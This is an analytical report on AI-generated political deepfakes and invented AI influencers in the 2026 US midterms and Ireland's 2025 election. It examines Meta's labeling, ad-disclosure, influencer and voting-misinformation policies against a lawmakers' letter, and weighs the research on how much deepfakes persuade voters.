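In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee released an 85-second video in which a lifelike fake of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, looks into the camera and reads out his old social media posts. The posts were real, but Dale's CNN article *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate* reported that the committee had added comments there is no evidence he made. In a transcript published by the committee, the fake Talarico reads a 2021 post calling radicalized white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat and then adds, "So true, so true." The added line makes the post sound like something Talarico was still saying enthusiastically in 2026.

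The words "AI GENERATED" stay in a corner of the screen for almost the whole video. Hany Farid, who teaches digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told CNN that he hadn't noticed the label at first. Congressman Kevin Mullin and his colleagues called the video "fabricated" and "life-like", but did not mention the label or that most of the words were Talarico's own.

The Georgia video went further, because the campaign wrote nearly everything in it. In November 2025 Representative Mike Collins, a Republican seeking Jon Ossoff's Senate seat, posted a clip made from Ossoff's official portrait and a synthetic version of his voice. Ossoff had in fact voted against ending a government shutdown. In the clip he says that it might hurt farmers but he wouldn't know, because "I've only seen a farm on Instagram." On a phone, viewers had to open the video in full screen and then tap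 again to clear the caption covering the disclaimer, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Jon Ossoff warned about deepfakes. Now he is one* (2025). The columnist had first heard of the video from a friend who couldn't believe what Ossoff was saying.

The newspaper then asked the leading Senate campaigns to promise not to fabricate an opponent's words or actions in this way. Only Ossoff's campaign clearly agreed, and Collins's said it would keep using every legal method (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Ossoff pledges not to use deepfake campaign videos, while Collins digs in* (2025)).

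The Atlanta newspaper and the progressive news site Common Dreams reported that both videos appeared on X. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026), the lawmakers' source for the videos, does not report either one appearing on Facebook or Instagram. Users may well have copied them there, but the videos are better evidence of what campaigns were willing to do than of how Meta handled such videos.

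The June parodies of Talarico are a better test of Meta. In one, he wears a dress and sings about transgender children to the tune of "My Favorite Things". *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) cites 1.4 million impressions, a figure from Meta's ad library. Impressions count how often the ads appeared on a screen, so one person could account for several. Citizens for Sanity spent a six-figure sum on the campaign, according to *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (Washington Examiner, 2026).

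The song could give viewers a false idea of Talarico's views, even though few would believe he had sung it. The lyrics have him favoring "changing the gender of all your offspring", but in an interview that month he opposed gender surgery for minors. Another ad shows him rolling out a welcome mat at the border fence. He had said the border should have both a welcome mat and "a lock on the door".

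Before Meta ended fact-checking in the US in April 2025, its partners could have rated these ads, although they might have called the song satire and so left it unrestricted. Community Notes do not cover ads, so no outside check has replaced the fact-checkers there. The old fact-checking exemption for politicians would generally have protected Collins's video even on Facebook, as well as an apparently AI-made image of Talarico as a woman that Texas governor Greg Abbott posted on Facebook in June.

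### Influencers who do not exist

The student who created Emily Hart uses the pseudonym Sam. He wanted money to help him emigrate to the United States, according to Ars Technica's *Indian med student rakes in thousands with AI-generated MAGA hottie* (2026), a republished WIRED article. Images of Hart posing with guns carried captions such as "abortion is murder, and all illegals must be deported". Sam sold her followers T-shirts and subscriptions to explicit images of her, which he made with Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's xAI. He said the work took 30 to 50 minutes a day.

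The letter's claim of "millions of views" relies on Sam's own account. He told WIRED that his reels were getting 3, 5 or 10 million views each, and that Hart gained more than 10,000 Instagram followers within a month (NDTV's *Emily Hart, Top MAGA Influencer, Turned Out To Be AI*). Instagram requires creators to disclose AI-generated content, but Sam posted for months without a label. Instagram banned the account in February for "fraudulent" activity, and a related Facebook page stayed up longer, according to IBTimes UK's *Indian Student Behind Top MAGA Influencer Emily Hart Admits She's AI*. The ban came about two months before WIRED exposed the scheme in April, but after Hart had found an audience.

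The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She's made with AI* (2026) describes another invented person, a soldier named Jessica Foster, whose Instagram account showed her walking beside President Trump on the day the strikes on Iran began.

Sam used politics to find customers, and there is no sign that he was trying to change a vote. His case is stronger evidence about Meta's defenses than about election interference. If one student could run a fake American's Instagram account for months in under an hour a day, a group with political aims could do the same, without having to sell anything that might expose it.

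### The false bulletin in Ireland

In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a Facebook account called "RTÉ News AI" posted a fake report in the style of RTÉ, the national broadcaster. In it, an imitation newsreader announces that Catherine Connolly has withdrawn from the race, and an imitation correspondent adds that Friday's vote is cancelled and that her rival, Heather Humphreys, will win automatically. This is the only example in the letter that could have kept people from voting.

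The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) reported that the video was shared nearly 200 times and that Meta removed it after the *Irish Independent* contacted the company. Ireland's Electoral Commission had also flagged the videos through a channel it had agreed with the platforms in advance. RTÉ's *Meta removes AI videos spreading Áras election misinformation* reported that the commission learned of the videos the evening before they were removed. X left the posts up with a "manipulated media" label.

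Meta says it typically removes deepfakes within seconds, The Irish Post reported. But earlier videos from the same account, which falsely claimed that more than half of all ballots had been spoilt, had stayed up for days. The newspaper reported that the fake videos had nearly 200,000 views in total.

Connolly led Humphreys 38% to 20% in a poll the week before, and she won. A lead that large would hide any effect the video had. In a close race, a message like this could matter by keeping some of a candidate's supporters at home, even if it changed nobody's opinion of her.

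The nearest American precedent is from 2024, when a consultant to a Democratic presidential campaign had somebody clone Joe Biden's voice for calls telling New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. Before the 2026 midterms, election officials were preparing for similar fakes on social media, such as a clip of armed people outside a polling place with a caption saying police had closed the site (Biometric Update's *Senator presses tech platforms to crack down on deepfakes before midterms*).

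### The likeness tool Meta withdrew

Mullin's office was largely right that the Muse Image feature, which Meta withdrew in July, worked without people's consent. According to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *Ex-Muse Me?* (2026), Meta had turned it on by default for public accounts, so Meta treated having a public account as consent unless the owner objected.

To opt out, users had to change a setting under "Sharing and Reuse" in Instagram (Fox Business' *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts*). Opting out did not remove images people had already made, according to an AI-written summary in OECD's *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026). The talent agency CAA told Axios that nobody should use a person's likeness without "clear, documented consent", and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged all Instagram users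 to opt out. When Meta withdrew the feature, it said it had meant "to give people control" over the use of their public content (MacRumors' *Meta Pulls AI Image Feature From Instagram Days After Launch* (2026)).

The press release dated the launch to "the last month", but Meta had launched and withdrawn the feature more than five weeks earlier. Candidates usually keep public accounts, so the feature would have exposed most of them by default, though Meta had a filter against defamatory images. Withdrawing it did little to stop political deepfakes, since other tools can work from any photograph, and Collins's campaign needed only Ossoff's Senate portrait.

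### Aisha Wahab's complaint

Aisha Wahab, the state senator who had complained of bot-like activity in her House race, told reporters that many of the suspicious accounts had "one friend and three posts" and no connection to the district. Her spokesman said the comments made specific false claims, including that she had assaulted a former staff member. According to KQED's *Aisha Wahab to File FEC Complaint Over Alleged Election Interference*, her campaign was preparing to ask Meta to analyze the activity. In its planned complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the campaign would ask whether the accounts were part of a paid effort that should have been reported under campaign finance law. Her opponent, Melissa Hernandez, said bots were attacking her campaign too.

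Wahab won the special election on August 18. No public report shows that she filed the complaint, or that the FEC or Meta reached a finding. A ruling would have dealt with undisclosed spending, and a volunteer running fifty fake accounts might not have broken the law on such spending.

Wahab won with 53.1% of the vote to Hernandez's 46.9%, a narrower margin than her 26-point win in the primary (Washington Examiner's *Aisha Wahab wins California House special election*). The accounts may have contributed to the drop, but a more obvious explanation is that outside groups spent millions of dollars against her between the two votes. An almost empty profile can also belong to a real person who rarely posts. Meta can check things outsiders can't, such as whether many accounts log in from the same device.

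### How many AI-made ads there were

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted ads that campaigns and outside groups had generated or enhanced with AI. Its totals rose quickly over the year.

| Count published in 2026 | Ads | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | At least $19.7 million |
| September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| October | 220 | More than $137 million |

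Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) gives the October figures and, for comparison, the 2024 total of only $50,000. After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported that 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with Republicans.

That imbalance is much larger than the difference in what the two parties' consultants consider acceptable. In a survey cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 68% of Republican and 56% of Democratic consultants thought it was ethical to make an ad entirely with AI if that was disclosed, while 20% and 11% thought it was ethical without disclosure.

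These totals do not measure deepfakes, because an ad with an AI-made background counts the same as one with a fake candidate. The researchers looked for news coverage of AI ads, AI disclaimers and visible signs of AI, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). They would therefore tend to miss a realistic, unlabeled ad that no journalist had noticed, and they call their count an underestimate. Some of the growth may come from better searching.

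AI ads were still a small part of the campaign, at least early on. In May, spending on congressional and governors' races had reached just under $2 billion, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026). The $19.7 million for AI ads was equivalent to about 1% of that.

None of these figures includes organic posts, which were the lawmakers' main concern. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) gives some idea of how such posts spread. It found that most synthetic images reached small audiences and that people who posted many of them usually had few followers. Highly realistic fakes were rare but drew more engagement than most other political fakes. The study covered images on platforms such as X and Reddit, so its findings may not apply to video on Facebook or Instagram.

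### Whether deepfakes change votes

Skeptics can point to the last two American elections. Tuquero noted that in 2024, people spreading false claims still relied mostly on older methods, such as real pictures with misleading captions. In 2026, Republicans ran most of the AI ads and suffered "bruising losses up and down the ballot" (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*). Talarico, one of the year's most deepfaked candidates, won his race.

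Those results show that AI ads did not prevent losses for the party that used them most. The ads may still have moved votes, since Talarico might have won by more without them. Experiments can better measure that effect because researchers can randomly choose who sees a fake.

Two experiments with 5,750 Americans compared deepfake videos of public officials with the same kind of misinformation in text and audio. PoliSciData's *Deepfakes Fool Voters — But Not More Than Headlines or Audio* reports that the videos deceived people, but no more than the other formats did. A campaign could therefore have done similar damage with an invented headline. The result depends on how convincing the fakes were, so newer video generators may have changed this.

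Utah Valley University's *Study Finds AI-Generated Videos Influence Voters as Effectively as Authentic Political Content* (2026) reports that, in a politically representative sample, deepfakes shaped opinion as much as authentic videos did, and participants overwhelmingly failed to recognize them. The detection result is worrying, but the persuasion comparison doesn't show how large the effect was. A deepfake that is as effective as a real campaign video would still change few votes if the real video changes few.

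A study in *Communication Research* found that fake videos reduced support for a politician even among viewers who suspected they were fake, and that fact-checks did not fully repair the damage (Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*). The reason may be that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave a negative feeling that remains after the viewer learns the event never happened, according to Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026). If so, the parodies of Talarico could have hurt him even among people who understood that they were parodies.

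Most experiments of this kind measure opinions soon after participants watch a clip, but a voter may see one weeks before the election and hear much else in between. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested longer exposure during the midterm campaign, with participants from California, Florida and South Dakota, and found that covert persuasion barely changed their political views. But the persuasion came from chatbots, not videos, and participants brought up the midterms in only 1,501 of 202,521 conversations (0.74%). The result is good evidence that hidden AI persuasion does not easily change people's politics, but weak evidence about the effect of an attack on a particular candidate.

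### What the studies may miss

A fake video can decide a small election even if its effect is too small for an experiment to detect. Suppose 10,000 people vote in a county race, and a fake video persuades 40 of them to switch from one candidate to the other. This changes the margin by 80 votes, but each candidate's support moves by only 0.4 percentage points. An experiment comparing two groups of 1,000 people in a close race has a margin of error of about 4 points, ten times the size of that shift, so it could not detect it.

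Local groups already use the technology. Reuters reported that in February 2026 the Republican committee of Loudoun County, Virginia, mixed real footage of Governor Abigail Spanberger with AI-generated clips of her promising "free stuff for illegals". Spanberger is well known and can answer through the press, but a school board candidate may have no reporter covering the race, and voters who see a fake clip may know little else about the candidate.

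An experiment that measures a video's average effect also does not show how that effect depends on timing. Talarico had months to respond to his deepfakes, while Connolly had two days. A video that appears on the last night of a campaign may leave no time for a journalist, a Community Note or the candidate to correct it.

Counting views post by post can also understate a campaign's reach. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee and critic of the company, told Xinhua that people can get around moderation because "you can just keep tweaking the post a little bit each time". If someone posts a hundred versions of a fake and each gets 1,000 views, every version looks insignificant, but together they have 100,000 views.

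The effect on trust may be the hardest to measure, because it extends to genuine material. The law professor Nathaniel Persily told Axios that the main harm is that bad actors can dismiss something real as a deepfake, rather than that AI fakes dupe people. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University added that constant vigilance is tiring and can lead people to assume that content is fake until proven otherwise. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that election officials in surveys named damage to public trust as one of their chief worries about AI content.

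Some experimental evidence supports this concern. A study for a political consultants' foundation found that an AI disclaimer made viewers more skeptical of an ad's message even when the ad contained no AI-generated material (Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*). An experiment that measures only whether a deepfake reduced its target's votes would miss that kind of harm.

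## How Meta labels AI content and discloses who paid

Whether Meta tells viewers that AI made a political video depends partly on how the video reaches them. Suppose someone uses AI to make a realistic clip in which a Senate candidate mocks farmers. Meta has different rules for when a supporter of the rival candidate posts the clip for free, when the rival campaign runs it as an ad, and when that campaign pays an influencer to post it.

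### A video that a user posts

Some AI tools embed a record of origin in the files they make, as metadata that viewers don't normally see. A common format for this record comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Meta. When Meta's software finds this record or a similar signal in an unpaid post, it adds an "AI info" label. Posts also get the label when users disclose that they used AI. According to Meta's midterm plan, published in February 2026, viewers can find out whether the label came from a signal or from the user.

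The first version of Meta's label, in 2024, read "Made with AI". Photographers objected because some Photoshop tools triggered it even when AI had barely changed the picture, and Meta changed the wording to "AI Info" (PetaPixel, *Instagram Changes 'Made with AI' Label to 'AI Info' After Widespread Backlash*, 2024). Meta explains on a help page that when signals indicate AI only modified a post, the label appears in the post's menu instead of on the post itself. That is fairer to photographers, but a real interview in which AI has changed a few words might also count as modified, so its label would appear only in the menu.

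In March 2026, the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) reported that Meta could automatically detect and label AI content only in still images. Video and audio got a label only if the user disclosed the use of AI or Meta's policy staff stepped in. The clip of the candidate would therefore get no automatic label, even if its C2PA record was intact.

Automatic labeling can also fail for still images. Not all AI tools attach the metadata, and users can easily strip it out before posting.

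The remaining method is disclosure by the user, which Meta required for realistic video and audio before the midterms, but a person who wants to deceive voters has a reason not to comply. Meta told the Board that it penalized users only for repeatedly failing to disclose, and only after its internal teams had taken up the case. The penalties could limit the distribution of a user's content or temporarily suspend some account features. Meta did not publish the criteria.

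Meta has two stronger labels for the most deceptive content.

| Label | When it applies | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| AI info | The file contains an AI signal, or the user discloses AI | Mostly software |
| High Risk | The content was digitally created or altered and is especially likely to deceive the public on an important matter | Meta's policy staff |
| High Risk AI | The same conditions, with reliable signs that AI was used | Meta's policy staff |

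The Board's case concerned a fake video of destroyed buildings in Haifa, posted during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. A Facebook page posing as a news source presented it as live footage, and it received more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but Meta's systems did not send it to a human reviewer. Software put it in a queue for fact-checkers, who never reviewed it. When the Board took the case, Meta decided that too much time had passed for a label to be useful.

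The Board ruled that Meta should have applied the High Risk AI label. After the Board asked about the accounts behind the page, Meta disabled three of them for breaking other rules, which removed the page and the video. Meta could have found those violations without deciding whether the video was fake.

The Board made seven recommendations. Mansour, a co-chair of the Board, described Meta's response of May 8, 2026, in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*. Meta refused to write a separate Community Standard for AI content. It reported partial progress on better detection, fuller records of origin and watermarks on the output of its own AI tools. It was still considering whether to use the High Risk labels more often and whether to explain its penalties. Mansour noted that a few earlier recommendations had been under consideration for more than two years.

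### Labeling is different from removal

A labeled video stays online, and none of the three labels automatically reduced a post's reach or removed it from recommendations. People who tried to reshare a labeled post might see a pop-up. Some Board members thought this was too weak for posts with High Risk labels and wanted Meta to limit their spread as well.

Meta moved toward labels partly on the Board's advice. In February 2024, after a case about a misleadingly edited video of President Biden, the Board recommended that Meta label misleading altered media instead of removing it, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025). The Board reasoned that being misleading does not by itself justify restricting a post. Čejková (2026) is more critical in *Meta's Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation*, describing a shift of responsibility onto users. The lawmakers had made the same complaint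 about Community Notes.

In question 2, the lawmakers asked which policies apply to AI-generated political content outside advertising, and how long Meta takes on average to remove it. The second part assumes that Meta removes such content, but a deepfake of a candidate can stay up unless it breaks another rule, such as those against inciting violence, interfering with voting, impersonating someone or running a scam. The clip about farmers would probably break none of these. For such a deepfake, the time Meta takes to label it would be a more useful figure, but Meta has not published one.

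### How often the labels appear

According to Meta, in 29 days of October 2024, users saw AI info labels on more than 360 million pieces of content on Facebook and more than 330 million on Instagram. They saw the Facebook labels over 380 billion times and clicked on them, or took some other action, about 26 million times, or roughly once every 15,000 views. Many people may have read the label without clicking, so the ratio doesn't show that they ignored it.

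These totals also don't show how much AI content had no label. To measure that, an auditor has to post material known to be AI-made and count the labels. Indicator did this in 2025 with 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled 169 (33%). Meta did not dispute the findings and was among the companies that called AI labeling a work in progress.

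Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 using images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Instagram came last, labeling 15 of 105 items (14%). LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram was the only platform that had not improved since the first test.

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news media, offered an explanation. Image files commonly record that AI made them in one of two places, a C2PA record or a field in the older photo metadata that IPTC maintains. IPTC concluded that Instagram seemed to check the older field but not C2PA. Instagram would therefore miss images from Google and OpenAI, which use C2PA, but not those from Meta's own generator, which uses the older field. If this is right, Instagram was not reading the one standard that Meta named in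 its midterm plan.

The audit was small and did not include Facebook. All three companies mark their output in some way, which made the test easier in one respect. Someone making a political deepfake can choose a tool that leaves no mark, so Instagram's success rate with deliberate fakes could be even lower than 14%. But that rate covers only automatic detection, and users who disclose their use of AI would raise the share of AI posts that carry a label.

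### The stricter rules after the vote

On December 2, 2026, a month after the midterms, Meta announced penalties for unlabeled AI content on Facebook and Instagram. Users must now label realistic AI images as well as video and audio. If Meta detects a post without the required label, it limits the post's reach and notifies the user, who can restore it to recommendations by disclosing the use of AI or asking for a review. Accounts that repeatedly fail to label AI content lose recommendations altogether, according to *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Dupré, 2026). Obviously unreal content and minor edits are exempt.

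Meta also introduced an "AI-generated profile" label for accounts built around an AI-generated person. Such an account is ineligible for recommendations if it does not carry the label (MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*). Instagram had offered an earlier "AI creator" label since May, and told creators that using it would not affect their reach. The new rule would have covered Emily Hart, the invented influencer in the lawmakers' letter.

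The new penalties address a weakness the Board identified nine months earlier, because users now lose reach if they don't disclose their use of AI. But Meta still has to detect the AI before it can penalize anyone. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Instagram's acknowledgment that its systems "may not always get this right". A mistake could now limit the reach of a genuine video of a candidate, whereas before it would only have added an unwanted label.

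### A political ad

To run the farmer clip as an ad, the rival campaign must first get authorized, which in the US means submitting official identification and a US mailing address. It must then add a verified "Paid for by" disclaimer naming who is responsible for the ad. Meta rejects political ads without a disclaimer, or takes them down if it notices later. Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* sets these requirements for ads about candidates, elections, ballot measures and social issues.

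The midterm plan requires advertisers to disclose AI "in certain cases". The detailed policy limits this to realistic images, video or audio made or edited with another company's generative AI tools, if the result does one of the following:

- It shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do.
- It shows a realistic person who does not exist or an event that did not happen, or alters footage of a real event.
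- It depicts an event that allegedly took place, but is not a true recording of it.

The farmer clip fits the first case. The policy has no exception for satire, so a realistic parody, such as the ads in which James Talarico appears to sing, would need disclosure too. When Meta announced the rule in November 2023, it exempted small changes such as resizing or sharpening an image, Fortune (2023) reported. Meta rejects an ad if it finds that the required AI disclosure is missing, and it may penalize advertisers who repeatedly fail to disclose.

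This largely answers question 4 of the letter, which asked whether advertisers must disclose AI-generated sound or images that would mislead a user. They must disclose the material if it is realistic and fits one of the three cases.

However, Meta narrowed the rule in 2026. It had previously covered anything "digitally created or altered", which would include a video that splices two real sentences together to change their meaning. The rule now covers only generative AI, so that edit would apparently not need to be disclosed. Google kept the broader test and requires election advertisers on its platforms to disclose "synthetic or digitally altered content" (Richardson, 2026, *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*).

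The current wording also leaves out Meta's own AI tools, probably because Meta can label their output without asking the advertiser. Meta says on a help page for advertisers that it puts a label at the top of an ad or in the ad's menu when its tools have created or substantially edited the ad's image.

In the same revision, Meta announced that from June 1, 2026 it would also use software to detect AI in ads. If the software finds material made with another company's AI tools, an AI info label appears under "About this ad" in the three-dot menu. Viewers who don't open the menu won't see the label, so it is more useful to journalists and opposing campaigns, who have a reason to look.

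They can also use the Ad Library, Meta's public archive, which had more than 18 million American entries in February 2026. It records a political ad's content, who paid for it, roughly how much they spent and how many people it reached. Political ads stay in the archive for seven years, while most others disappear when they stop running.

Meta blocks new political ads in the last week of the campaign, because there may be too little time to contest new claims. Ads that have already been shown at least once can keep running (Campaigns and Elections' *Meta Will Continue Banning New Political Ads Before Election Day*). A campaign could therefore show the farmer clip briefly eight days before the vote and keep running it until the polls closed. Its opponent would at least have a chance to find the ad in the archive and respond. The block does not apply to unpaid posts, so a supporter could still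 publish a new deepfake the night before the vote.

### Scam ads with deepfakes of politicians

The evidence on whether advertisers follow these rules comes mainly from scam ads. Dingell and Pfluger's October 2025 letter (Office of Rep. Debbie Dingell, 2025) relied on *Meta Awash in Deepfake Scam Ads*, an investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group that studies technology companies.

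The researchers used the Ad Library to list the biggest political advertisers over four periods of up to 90 days, each ending on July 1, 2025. They classified an advertiser as a scammer if it met at least two of five criteria. These included offering government benefits that fact-checkers had found to be fake and having had ads removed by Meta for deceptive practices. They identified 63 such advertisers, which had run more than 150,600 political ads and spent $49 million.

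Dingell and Pfluger wrote that many of the ads used fabricated videos of public officials. The researchers wrote "some" in their key findings and "many" when describing their method, but gave no total for the deepfakes. The figure of 150,600 covers all the political ads these advertisers ran.

In one ad, a deepfake of President Trump promised every American a $5,000 check. The advertiser, Relief Eligibility Center, had changed the words in footage of a real speech on tariffs. It paid no more than $3,000 to run the ad, which targeted people over 65 and reached an estimated audience of more than a million before Meta removed it. The ad fell under the AI disclosure rule, but the researchers found no sign of a disclosure. Another advertiser used a deepfake of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who later signed the August 2026 letter.

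Meta's authorization process did not keep these advertisers out. One of them, Health Benefits for Seniors, spent more than $900,000 even though its disclaimers lacked the website or mailing address that Meta requires. Meta had removed ads from all 63 advertisers within the previous year, yet 30 were still advertising at the end of September 2025. Six accounts each spent over $1 million before Meta disabled them or they were deleted.

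Over the 90-day period, the researchers found at least 45 scam advertisers among 21,899 political advertisers, or about 0.2%. They looked only at the biggest spenders, so the true share could be higher, and the investigation does not show how often political ads break Meta's rules. Those 45 advertisers spent more than $18 million in that time, and one scam advertiser was the fifth-largest political spender on Meta's platforms over 30 days.

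Meta declined to comment to the researchers or to say what it does with revenue from scam ads. It told *The New York Times* that it enforced its rules vigorously and would invest in new technical defenses, and that scammers "constantly evolve their tactics". In its midterm plan four months later, it said it was using facial recognition to detect ads that misuse the images of public figures.

Dingell and Pfluger had asked how much money Meta made from repeat violators. A letter from the bipartisan Stop Scams Caucus (2026) cites a much broader estimate by Meta, reported by Reuters, that 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, came from scams and other ads that broke its rules. Most of that money presumably had nothing to do with politics, but the estimate suggests that strict enforcement would be expensive for Meta.

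### A paid influencer

If the rival campaign pays an influencer to post the farmer clip, the post is still organic, so Meta's ad rules, including the final-week block, apply only if someone also pays Meta to promote it. The influencer would still have to disclose the use of AI, like any other user.

Meta's branded content rules require a creator who receives something of value for a post to tag the partner who provided it, which adds a "paid partnership" label. After Michael Bloomberg's presidential campaign paid popular Instagram accounts to post jokes about him, Facebook confirmed in February 2020 that American campaigns could pay creators for posts if the creators used the tag.

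Paid influencers must therefore disclose only part of the information covered by question 3, which is about their compensation and its sources. The tag names a partner but not the amount paid. If the partner is a marketing agency or a nonprofit, viewers may not learn who provided the money. Meta also cannot see a campaign's direct payment to an influencer, so it relies on the influencer's honesty, much as it relies on users' honesty about AI video. The midterm plan does not mention paid influencers.

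Federal law gives viewers little additional information about who paid for a post. Campaigns must report their spending to the Federal Election Commission, but a payment made through a consulting firm may appear only under the firm's name. When the commission updated its rules on online disclaimers in 2022, it did not require influencers to state in a post that a campaign had paid them.

Some states have gone further. A law California passed in 2023 requires people to disclose when a political committee has paid them to post about a candidate or ballot measure, and the Texas Ethics Commission adopted a similar rule in 2024. Both were written for state and local campaigns, but federal campaign finance law governs the congressional races that most concerned the lawmakers.

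## False voting information, election officials and staffing

Meta's rules require it to remove a post that gives the wrong date for the election, while a deepfake of a candidate can usually stay on Facebook with a label. Meta kept those rules when it ended fact-checking in the US. It also kept its Election Operations Center, the alerts it lets election officials send and its work against covert influence networks. In questions 1, 5, 6 and 7 of their letter, the lawmakers asked about the people and procedures behind these safeguards.

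### What Meta removes

Under Meta's *Misinformation* policy, the company removes false claims about:

- when, where and how to vote or register;
- who can vote, what voters must bring and whether a vote will be counted;
- whether a candidate is running;
- catching a communicable disease by voting;
- conditions at a US polling place that would make voting impossible, as verified by an election authority.

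Meta also removes false or unverified claims that immigration agents are at a polling place. This stricter test makes sense because such a rumor can keep people at home before anyone checks it. But if agents did appear, Meta could take down the first accurate warnings.

Meta's *Coordinating Harm and Promoting Crime* policy bans offers to buy votes and instructions for voting illegally. It also bans claims that voting will lead to arrest or deportation, calls for coordinated interference, and threats to watch voters if the post hints at intimidation. Meta needs "additional information and/or context" to enforce these three bans, so a reviewer who sees only the post may be unable to act.

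Meta's list of banned voting falsehoods has barely changed since the 2020 election, when Facebook (2020) promised to enforce the ban on such content "even if it comes from a politician". Meta revised its misinformation policy three times between January and April 2025, as it was ending fact-checking, but did not change the list.

The list does not include general claims that an election is rigged. AP's *Misinformation about voting spreads just before Election Day* (2026) reported that false posts late in the campaign often alleged rigging or fraud. One claimed that touchscreen machines in several states were switching votes from Democrats to Republicans. Officials said the cause was almost always user error or a screen that needed recalibrating. Meta might treat this as a false claim about whether a vote will be counted, but the wording is unclear. If Meta leaves such posts up, only Community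 Notes can correct them, and notes on election claims often fail.

Meta also has to find the posts. In 2020 it said it worked to "proactively identify and remove" attempts to suppress voting. In its February 2026 midterm plan, Meta said it removes violations "when we become aware of it", but that wording doesn't prove it has stopped looking for them. Before Australia's 2023 referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament, Meta searched for phrases such as "double vote", according to the Oversight Board. That method could not distinguish a false notice that a polling place has moved from a true one, because both would use the same words. To tell them apart, Meta needs someone who knows where the polling place is, usually a local election official.

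### "The same comprehensive measures"

A copy of Meta's February announcement, *How Meta is preparing for the 2026 US midterm elections* (2026), opens with a list of takeaways, the first of which is that Meta's approach "follows the same comprehensive measures we have taken for years". The main text makes a weaker claim, referring only to "the policies and safeguards we have established over time".

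The table compares what Meta published before three elections. The 2022 figures come from a fact sheet by Meta (2022) and an earlier statement in which Meta also named the FBI as a partner. The 2024 figures come from Meta's fact sheet for that election.

| | 2022 midterms | 2024 elections | 2026 midterms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff working on the election | "Hundreds of people" across more than 40 teams | No figure | No figure |
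| Safety and security staff worldwide | More than 40,000 | About 40,000 | No figure |
| Safety and security spending | About $5 billion in 2021 | More than $20 billion since 2016 | More than $30 billion over a decade |
| Federal agencies named as partners | FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | None | None |
| US fact-checking partners | 10 | 11 | None |
| Influence networks removed since 2017 | More than 150 | More than 200 | 200 |
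| Notifications sent by election officials | Over 80 million by August 2022 | Over 540 million since 2020 | Over 1 billion in total |

Meta's claim is true of several safeguards. The voting rules are the same, and Meta describes the Election Operations Center in almost the same words as in 2024. Election officials are sending many more voting alerts, which are Facebook notifications to people in their area about registering and voting. The alerts help counter false information because officials can send correct details without waiting for Meta to find or judge a post.

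The claim is not true of fact-checking, which Meta counted among its main election safeguards in 2022 and 2024. The 2026 plan also does not mention the earlier ban on ads that question the legitimacy of an upcoming election, although this omission alone does not show that Meta dropped the ban.

Some of the differences predate January 2025. Meta had already left federal agencies out of its 2024 fact sheet, issued while Joe Biden was president. In August 2022, Brooklyn Eagle's *Meta mum on election misinformation efforts as midterms loom* reported that Meta was "quietly curtailing" some safeguards against voting misinformation and foreign interference. The lawmakers praised Meta's work in "earlier cycles, before the rollbacks", but some of the decline may have begun before the changes they described.

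### Why $30 billion does not answer question 1

In Question 1, the lawmakers asked for the staff and budget that Meta devoted to US elections in 2026, compared with 2020 and 2024. Meta's $30 billion is a running total, which grows even if annual spending falls. For example, a company that spends $5 billion a year for five years and then $1 billion a year for the next five reaches $30 billion.

In November 2023, Meta's *Our approach to elections* (2023) put the company's safety spending since 2016 at more than $20 billion. If the total had passed $30 billion by February 2026, Meta spent roughly $10 billion in 27 months, or about $4.4 billion a year. That is close to the $5 billion it spent in 2021, so the totals don't suggest that overall safety spending collapsed. The estimate is rough because Meta gave both totals only as "more than" a round number.

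The totals cover safety work worldwide, so they would not show whether Meta had halved its US election team while spending more on other work, such as fighting scams.

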